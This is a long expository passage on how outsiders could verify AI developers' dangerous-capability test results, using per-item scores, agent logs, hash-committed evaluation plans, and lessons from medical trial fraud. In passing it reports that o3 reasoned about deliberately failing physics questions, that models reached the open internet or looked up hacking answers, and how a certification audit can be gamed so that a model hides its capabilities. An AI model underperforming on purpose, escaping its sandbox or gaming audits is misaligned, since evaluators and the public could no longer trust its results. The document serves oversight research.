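- Each score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or 2.54 points.
- If the outsider treats the runs as unrelated samples, ρ is 0 and the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.54, or 3.59 points. The smallest detectable difference is 2.8 times that, or about 10 points.
- If the per-item marks correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference is √0.4 × 2.54, or 1.60 points. The smallest detectable difference is about 4.5 points.

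Reaching 4.5 points without matching would take five times as many questions. An outsider can't calculate ρ from the two averages alone and needs both parties' marks on each question. Epoch AI could have made its comparison of eight developers' scores more precise by matching questions if the developers had published their marks on each one.

However, a correlation of 0.8 is probably optimistic for single runs. At 85% accuracy, the two runs would disagree on only about 5% of questions, or ten out of 198. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of different models and found a pattern that implies a typical correlation of about 0.5. Wang's statistical model of how difficulty varies between questions implies about the same correlation for two runs of one model, because models answer many questions inconsistently.

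*WatchPoint* (2026) reports that when the same model attempted 980 web development tasks twice, 11.5% of them passed on one attempt and failed on the other, even with the temperature set to zero.

If the two runs have the same true score, the standard error of the difference is √(d/n), where d is the share of items on which they disagree and n is the number of items. The table applies this formula to 198 questions.

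| Assumption | Share of items on which the runs disagree | Smallest detectable difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.8 at 85% accuracy | 5.1% | 4.5 |
| Same disagreement as in WatchPoint | 11.5% | 6.7 |
| Correlation of 0.5 at 85% accuracy | 12.8% | 7.1 |
| Unrelated samples at 85% accuracy | 25.5% | 10.0 |

Matching helps less when a model is very inconsistent. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a 200-question test of models that use a scientific simulator, GPT-5.1 switched between right and wrong on 59% of the questions over four runs. On average, two of those runs would disagree on at least 29% of the questions. With that much disagreement, the smallest detectable difference on 198 questions would be about 11 points.

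Repeating the test reduces this problem. At a correlation of 0.5, if both parties ran every question four times and averaged the marks, the smallest detectable difference would fall from 7.1 points to about 3.6, or to about 1.8 with 16 runs each. Wang calculates that, without matching, two typical models must differ by about 11 points on a 164-question coding test for the difference to be statistically significant. Matching lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

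Matching can also show when two averages are equal only by coincidence. Singh compared models' scores with those of a baseline version in 1,707 cases, mostly to see what changed when developers compressed a model to make it cheaper to run. The averages were identical in 145 cases, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

Such coincidences matter for tests of dangerous capabilities. In the earlier example, a model could do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but scored 45% in both tests, because of weak prompting in the developer's and refusals in the outsider's. Per-item results would probably show that the model failed different tasks in each run. If the tasks were too hard to complete by luck, the outsider could count every task the model completed in either run, which would bring the estimate closer to 60%.

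A significant difference between matched runs could still come from an innocent difference in set-up, but the records would help an outsider find the cause, for instance by showing that all the extra failures were refusals.

### What patient records revealed

Medical journals have the same problem as readers of model reports, because authors usually submit averages for groups of patients. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 trials submitted to that journal, where Carlisle was an editor. For 153 of them, Carlisle also examined a spreadsheet with each patient's data.

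| | With patient records | Without patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Fatally flawed, in Carlisle's judgment | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

"False data" included copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not the authors knew. Carlisle colored the spreadsheet cells by value to reveal repeated patterns, looked for sequences repeated down a column, and counted how often each final digit appeared. The median spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells, while a typical paper gave about ten averages for its patients at the start of the trial.

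Carlisle also used those averages to test whether the patient groups were more alike, or less alike, than random assignment would usually make them. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 passed at a threshold of p = 0.01.

The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the benefit of having records, because the two groups of trials already differed. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for records only when something looked wrong, such as a strange result or earlier false data from the same authors. The journal then began asking for them routinely, but only for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most papers. Trials from some of those countries, including China and Egypt, had higher rates of false data than others.

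A comparison over time avoids much of this problem because it counts every submitted trial, with or without records. After the policy changed, the share of trials with records rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% (12 of 314) to 29% (61 of 212). A change in the mix of countries can't explain the whole increase, because the share also rose among trials from mainland China alone, from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49. Carlisle may also have become better at spotting false data, and no second person independently assessed the trials. Still, an increase this large suggests that the records helped Carlisle find much more of the false data.

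From June 2023 to February 2024, the journal requested patient data and statistical code for every randomized trial it sent for peer review, according to *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024). This was fairer than its earlier way of choosing trials because editors could not choose whom to ask, though authors could still fail to reply.

Even with the records, Carlisle missed some fabrications at first. In one trial, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another, which the journal had already published, Carlisle found copied blocks of data only after sorting 536 rows by age, height and weight. Analyzing that spreadsheet took more than 24 hours.

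### Logs of tasks with many steps

When a test requires a model to act over many steps, for example to break into a computer system, a pass or fail mark leaves out most of what happened. A log records the instructions and tools the model received, each action and its result, any reasoning the model wrote down, and how the grader judged the outcome. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can properly interpret such a test without its logs.

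Kirgis and colleagues' main example is the airline version of τ-Bench, in which a model acts as a customer service agent who talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and must follow the airline's policy. They searched the logs of 13 models for tasks that almost no model completed and that stronger models failed relatively often. They had language models compare the logs with the official answers, then checked the results by hand.

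A review found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the model had to follow. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had database or grading errors. The main score is the share of tasks that a model completes in all five attempts. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the models' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

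Removing the tasks that models fail always raises a score, even if those tasks are merely hard. The correction is justified here because the logs show that the test was at fault. A second research group had independently found many of the same errors. Similar errors in a test for dangerous capabilities would make a model look safer than it was, and the developer would have little incentive to look for them.

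Logs can reveal both overestimates and underestimates of a model's abilities. CAISI found models looking up the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs, which would make them appear more dangerous than they were. METR traced a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance to a scoring bug. In one log, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should intentionally get physics questions wrong because a high score would be penalized, while an average would have shown only that it got them wrong.

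Reading logs takes a lot of work. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, it scanned 481 million transcripts and examined 9.2 million more closely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Even so, it did not find an incident from January until August. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using language models to read the logs and comparing a sample of their judgments with people's. A set of danger tests would produce far fewer logs than Anthropic scanned, so outsiders could plausibly analyze them.

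### What the records leave out

A complete and accurate file from one run doesn't show how many other runs there were. If a developer ran the 198-question test five times and published the file with the lowest score, every mark in it would be correct. Because the runs share their questions, the published score would be only one or two points too low on average, and even a matched comparison would rarely detect so small a bias. Choosing among several prompts or model versions could lower the score much more.

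Per-item results also reveal little about weak elicitation, because they can't show what the model would have done with a better prompt. The records do show the prompt and settings, and a specialist might notice that the model kept running out of time or lacked an obvious tool.

Careless fabrication might leave copied passages, like those in Carlisle's spreadsheets. A developer could avoid this by running a weaker model and presenting its answers as the stronger model's. Because a model did produce the answers, their patterns would be natural, and the file alone might not raise suspicion. Exposing the substitution would take a re-run, a disclosure by an employee, or access to the developer's systems.

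### Limiting the hazards of publication

Publishing everything from a test of dangerous capabilities would create risks. A correct answer about a virus might help someone make a weapon. Future models might learn the answers in training, which would spoil the test and could teach them the dangerous knowledge. Logs might reveal a company's prompts, tools and methods to competitors.

The next table compares four ways of limiting these risks.

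| Method | What outsiders can still check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish marks and item numbers without any text | Averages, missing items and matched comparisons | Outsiders can't re-mark the responses |
| Publish after a delay | Everything, but late | Hazardous material may stay hazardous |
| Redact parts of the responses or logs | Test conditions, tool errors and many refusals | The developer may remove too much |
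| Give vetted reviewers full access | Everything, but only the reviewers can do it | The public has to trust the reviewers |

Publishing the mark for each question without its text looks like the best starting point for tests of dangerous capabilities, because it removes most of the hazard and keeps the gain in statistical power. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shows that this can work. It analyzed GPQA Diamond results from 53 people and released a row for each person and question, with an anonymous number, the question's identifier, a count of the answers and their accuracy. The rows contain no question text but are enough to reproduce the main analysis.

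A developer could do the same for the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio could then compare its own marks with the developer's, question by question, as long as both had used the same version. A list of which questions the model got right would reveal almost nothing about the developer's methods, so trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding it. The developer would need to leave out any topic labels that would show which dangerous skills the model had.

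Delayed release suits ordinary benchmarks better than tests with hazardous content, because instructions for making a pathogen don't become safe after a year. OpenEval suggests releasing items after a fixed period, such as one evaluation cycle, or keeping some items secret and comparing scores on the secret and public ones. A model that did much better on the public items may have learned them in training. OpenEval also argues that a public record of test items would help developers filter those items out of training data, but this only works if developers choose to do it.

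Re-marking answers and reading full logs will usually require vetted reviewers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving evaluators access to non-public information and having them publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Developers could redact only narrowly defined material, and evaluators would keep editorial control and explain whether any redaction affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information for it and let METR publish without their approval. But *Embedded Assessments* acknowledges that detailed reports take more work and could expose vulnerabilities, which may make companies less willing to take part voluntarily.

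The cost of publishing is a weaker objection. The developer has already paid to generate the responses, so the remaining work is mostly converting, checking and uploading them. For tests of dangerous capabilities, specialists would also have to decide what to remove, which could take them a long time if the release included logs.

### What developers release now

Developers still mostly publish averages. Reed and colleagues graded model reports from 2025 and found that they lacked even an example question. Reuel and colleagues examined a much larger collection of public results, in which 93.9% of the model-and-metric combinations lacked the temperature setting and 95.6% lacked the maximum response length. For tests in which models act over many steps, every combination lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the model's resources.

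Singh looked for per-item results behind 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original. The claims came from research papers, model cards and software documentation. None of the sources had released per-item results for the tests its claim relied on, although three had released them for other tests. The tests behind the claims measure ordinary skills such as mathematics, so hazardous content can't explain the omission. Habit and the lack of any requirement seem more likely explanations.

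Some public leaderboards publish more. Kirgis and colleagues report that SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which test software and computer skills, have begun releasing logs along with results.

Developers study the transcripts of their own tests for dangerous capabilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts at random and used a model to look for refusals and deliberate underperformance, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would deliberately underperform without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. The post expresses doubt that this will remain true of more capable models. Outside reviewers with the same 1,000 transcripts could repeat the search with other methods and check whether the tasks worked and the answers were scored correctly.

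## Hash commitments, from Anthropic's vulnerability ledger to evaluation plans

A developer could publish a hash commitment to its plan before the test to address some of the doubts that per-item results leave, such as how many other runs there were. Anthropic has used hash commitments since April 2026 for flaws its models find in other people's software.

### How a hash fixes a hidden document

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin with 2cf24dba. The code for "Hello", with a capital H, begins with 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same code, and even the smallest edit gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its code.

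Publishing a document's hash commits the publisher to that document without revealing it. To open the commitment, the publisher releases the document, and anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) says that a secure commitment must be binding and hiding. It is binding if nobody can open it to a different document, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the document before it is opened.

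Good hash functions are binding for practical purposes. To swap one document for another later, a developer would need both to have the same hash. With the 224-bit codes that Anthropic used in April, finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts per second would need more than 160 million years. A plain hash isn't always hiding, though, because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Adding a long random secret to the document before hashing it prevents this.

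### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% of them were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without details outsiders couldn't check the claim. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published 15 hashes in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Each hash covered either a report on a flaw or a program that exploits one, in software such as web browsers, the Linux kernel and cryptography libraries. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

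Anthropic launched a public ledger of such hashes on 22 May. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a public security mailing list, that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers. By 2 November, the ledger had 7,349 entries (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of the file behind each hash: the project's name, the flaw's type and location, the time of discovery, severity ratings, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, and a second hash for the program that demonstrates it. At first the ledger shows only the file's hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has told the maintainers about the flaw, and reveals the entry when the time allowed for a fix runs out.

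Anthropic has opened only a small share of the entries. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) counted 27 opened entries in June. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) later found 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects among 2,736 entries. Those 202, about 7% of the ledger, appear to be the entries Anthropic had opened by September. The November page gives no total.

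Most of the delay is innocent, because people have to review the reports and maintainers have to write the patches. But in June, ten entries had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline without being opened. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline for flaws the company reports from January 2027 onward, to 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 days for the rest.

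### What a match proves

If a revealed file matches its hash, Anthropic had exactly that file when it published the hash. The match doesn't show that the flaw is real, that Claude found it without help, or that it is serious. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashed files they haven't yet revealed "could be empty".

Evidence that the findings are real and their severity ratings accurate has to come from other people, because a file can match its hash even if its claims are wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November, and maintainers had patched 629 flaws. The outside evidence on severity was less favorable. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

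A match alone also doesn't establish the date. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. Garrity found a similar problem with the dates when entries were supposedly opened, because Anthropic updated the page in large batches. Outsiders can be sure of a date only if someone outside Anthropic saved a copy of the hash at the time.

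The ledger also doesn't cover everything the models found. It lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, while the models had produced 37,966 candidates by November. Anthropic can withdraw an entry, for instance because the flaw was already known or because an edit to the file produced a new hash. If it withdraws the entry before opening it, the public sees only the hash, the date and the word "withdrawn". Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries in September, or 9% of the ledger.

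That rule makes sense for bug reports, many of which turn out to be mistaken. But in a ledger of evaluation plans it would be a serious loophole, because a developer could withdraw any plan that led to an unwelcome result.

### A protocol for an evaluation plan

A developer could use the same technique for a dangerous capability evaluation in seven steps:

1. Write down the model version, the tests, the number of runs, the scoring method, the threshold and the grounds for excluding a run.
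2. Add a random secret, such as 64 random characters.
3. Hash the plan and the secret together.
4. Post the hash to a public log that somebody else runs, which numbers and timestamps each entry.
5. Run the tests.
6. Publish the results together with the plan and the secret.
7. Let anyone recompute the hash, check it against the log, and compare the plan with the report.

In a hypothetical plan, a developer might commit to running a 200-question virology test four times on a named model without safeguards. The score would be the average of all four runs, and the threshold would be 60%. The developer could discard a run only if a technical fault cut off more than 5% of the answers, and would then have to repeat it once and report both runs.

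Specifying these details in advance rules out later choices that can greatly change a result. For example, Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's average score on the creative biology questions instead of its much higher best-of-30 score. A plan posted beforehand could have shown that Anthropic made this choice before seeing either score.

If nothing in the plan is sensitive, the developer can post the plan itself, which is simpler and lets outsiders criticize it before the tests start. Hashing is useful when early publication would reveal something hazardous or let the model's developers train it on the test questions.

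### How the protocol can fail

Without a random secret, a short plan is easy to guess from its hash. Suppose every plan follows a standard form and outsiders know everything except the model version (20 possibilities), the number of runs (50), the threshold (100) and the scoring rule (10). That leaves a million possible plans, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second. Hashing a long random secret with the plan makes this search infeasible, but the developer must then keep the secret safe, because nobody can check the plan without it. Anthropic lists no random secret among its ledger's fields. Its descriptions of flaws are probably too long and specific to guess word for word, but outsiders could guess a plan written on a standard form.

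A more serious problem is that the log can't show whether the developer had already run the tests. The developer could try several set-ups in private, find one that gives a low score, commit to it and then repeat the test as if for the first time. One remedy is for an outside organization to hold the questions and release them only after the hash is in the log. Another is to draw fresh questions from a large pool, using a random number that nobody could have known when the developer committed. With fresh questions, a score that was low by luck in the private runs wouldn't carry over, but a weak prompt found in those runs could still lower the score. An auditor could look for earlier runs in the developer's computing records.

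Plans can also be too vague to violate. A developer that commits to "appropriate tests with adequate elicitation" can later reveal its plan and claim to have followed it, whatever tests it ran. The log could reject any plan that leaves a required field blank, but a program can't judge whether the entries are meaningful. An expert reader, bound to secrecy if necessary, would have to approve the plan before the tests begin. The plan should also include the prompts and the scoring software, which are harder to reinterpret afterwards than a description of them.

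Even a precise plan is of little use if the developer tests one model and releases another. The plan can include a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and an auditor inside the company can check that the released model has the same hash. If the developer tests a version without safeguards, the plan should identify both that version and the released one and list their differences. Customers can't make this check because they can query the model but can't see its weights. Balan and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that would let a company show which model produced an answer while keeping the weights secret, but they knew of no system that covers the whole process from training data to answers.

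Finally, a developer could commit to many plans and open only the one with the best result. Suppose a model is dangerous, but each plan has a 5% chance of giving a falsely reassuring result. If the plans' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k plans gives such a result is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Plans committed | Chance of at least one falsely reassuring result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
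| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The hash of the opened plan would match, and its timestamp would be genuine. Meta's 27 private variants made the same kind of selection possible on Chatbot Arena. To prevent this, the log's operator should number each developer's entries and require the developer to open all of them by a fixed date, including abandoned plans. Outsiders should treat any plan still closed after that date as bad news. The operator also has to verify who is posting, or a developer could hide its spare plans under other names.

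### What registration changed in medicine

Medical researchers have had a similar system for more than 25 years, mostly without the cryptography. Before a trial starts, they enter its plan, including the primary outcome (the main result the trial will measure), in a public registry. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to consider trials for publication only if they had been registered in advance.

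Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered before publication.

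Chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = 0.0005). Kaplan and Irvin also found that the later trials compared treatments with placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons don't explain the fall. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which is their best evidence that registration mattered. If the researchers running those 12 trials had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the later success rate might have been close to the earlier one.

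Still, we can't credit registration with the whole difference, because the later trials were all more recent as well as registered. Fewer promising heart drugs were in development by then, and patients may have been receiving better standard care, which would leave less room for a new treatment to help. In Kaplan and Irvin's table, 18 of the 25 later trials also began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov didn't yet exist, so the researchers may well have registered those trials before seeing the results, but not before starting.

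Registration didn't end selective reporting. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all medical. It estimated that 29–37% of studies had at least one discrepancy between the planned and published primary outcomes. Some of these changes were harmless or openly explained, but many of the 70 articles didn't record which ones.

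More recent counts are similar. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials on digestive and liver diseases. In 32 of them the researchers changed when they measured the outcome, in 21 they left out a registered primary outcome, and in 13 they promoted a secondary outcome to primary. The comparison excluded another 27 trials because their primary outcomes were too imprecise to check, the same problem a vague evaluation plan would create.

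*Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* reports that the primary outcomes in 124 of 466 publications didn't match the registration at all, and that only four publications gave specific reasons for a mismatch. Such changes also seem to favor positive results. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a study of stroke trials in which researchers tended to leave out negative findings and add positive ones.

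### Somebody has to compare the plan with the report

Anyone could have found all these discrepancies by comparing the registry with the article, but hardly anyone did. The 2023 review found only one project that had tried to correct the published record. That project's researchers checked 67 trials in five journals over six weeks and sent the editors 58 letters, one for each trial with a discrepancy. In a later experiment, sending peer reviewers the registered plan along with the manuscript made no detectable difference. Another group tested only whether it was feasible to give one reviewer the specific job of comparing the two documents.

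Even with a hash commitment, someone still has to compare the report with the plan. Recomputing the hash takes less than a second, but it shows only that the plan is the one the developer committed to. If the plan called for four runs and the report describes three, the hash will still match.

Checking reports against plans should be easier for AI developers than for medicine, though. Anthropic's model reports are too few for most forensic tests, but one careful reader could check them all. A developer could also list each item of its plan beside what it did, with a reason for every change. If the plan were in a standard format, a program could flag missing tests and altered thresholds, and people would then judge the developer's reasons.

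A deviation found this way is better evidence than a statistical flag, because a missing run can be observed directly, with no false-positive rate to dispute. It still doesn't prove intent, since a test may break halfway through, and sticking to the broken plan would also mislead readers.

### Commitments in AI research

Some AI researchers already commit to their evaluation plans. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, asked three models to work out the laws of imaginary worlds, including one where force equals mass times velocity. Before collecting any data, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts for each world in a file and hashed it. Software recomputed the hash whenever anyone changed the project, so even a one-character edit would cause an error. Zhang could correct a mistake only by creating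 a new version and flagging it in the results.

Zhang calls this registration irreversible, which is slightly overstated. The hash is stored in the same project as the plan, and the project's owner can rewrite its history. An entry in a log kept by someone else would be better evidence, but the method is still much stricter than the usual practice of describing the criteria afterwards.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses hashes to hide answers instead of plans. The questions in a dangerous capability test are public, but the correct answers appear only as hashes. A tester hashes the model's answer and checks whether it matches the published hash, so outsiders can run the test without receiving a guide to making weapons.

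Guessing is the main weakness here too. Testers need to be able to hash an answer themselves, so the scheme can't include a random secret. Bricman instead uses a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. At that speed, someone could find a yes-or-no answer within two minutes and try a list of 10,000 chemical names in about a week, or much less with many processors. Answers must also match exactly, which rules out most questions about how to do something. A hashmark also wouldn't stop a developer that wanted a low score from using a poor prompt.

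The Discovery Certification Protocol comes closer to what danger tests need. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* to check whether AI research agents have really discovered something. Researchers register the model, tools, budget, stopping rule and statistical analysis before the run, and freeze the agent's final output before anyone sees its score on a sealed test.

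Every audit that starts also counts against an error allowance fixed in advance, even if nobody finishes it. If the same rule applied to the ten evaluation plans above, a developer would gain nothing by abandoning one. A total allowance of 5% would leave 0.5% for each plan and reduce the chance of at least one falsely reassuring result from 40% to about 5%.

Ning and colleagues assume that the party making the claim may cheat, so a formal audit needs an independent authority to hold the sealed test and keep the records. No such authority has taken part yet. Ning and colleagues ran the published audits themselves, and none led to a formal certificate.

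### Certified models that fail on new data

Cryptographers have proposed a further step, called cryptographic model certification, in which a company commits to its model and then proves mathematically that this model passed a test, without revealing the weights. This would prevent the company from inventing scores or switching to a different model.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show how a company can still cheat if it knows the test questions before it commits. The company designs its training data so that a model trained normally on it will pass the test but fail elsewhere. One of their models scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. The proof was valid, and standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data detected nothing wrong. Six of the nine published certification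 schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

Those attacks were on tests of accuracy, fairness and privacy. A developer that knew the questions in a danger test could presumably train its model to fail them while leaving most of the dangerous knowledge intact. Luck and colleagues propose using test data independent of both the model and its training data. For a danger test, this means that the developer commits to the model first and someone else then supplies the questions. Reusing the questions for the next model would bring the problem back if the developer had learned enough of them.

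### Whether developers commit to their danger tests

It is unclear whether any developer commits to complete plans for its danger tests in advance, since one could do so privately with an auditor. Public commitments by the developers discussed so far cover only parts of a plan. For example, Anthropic set marks for its RNA design task beforehand, and safety frameworks contain some thresholds, mostly expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's ledger covers software flaws, not evaluation plans.

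Committing to evaluation plans in the same way would probably not be technically difficult for Anthropic, which already has a standard file format, a public list of hashes and instructions for checking them, and has used them for thousands of documents. It would need an outside log to supply the dates and a rule requiring it to reveal the documents behind withdrawn entries too. It would also have to define a dangerous result before it knew how the model had scored.
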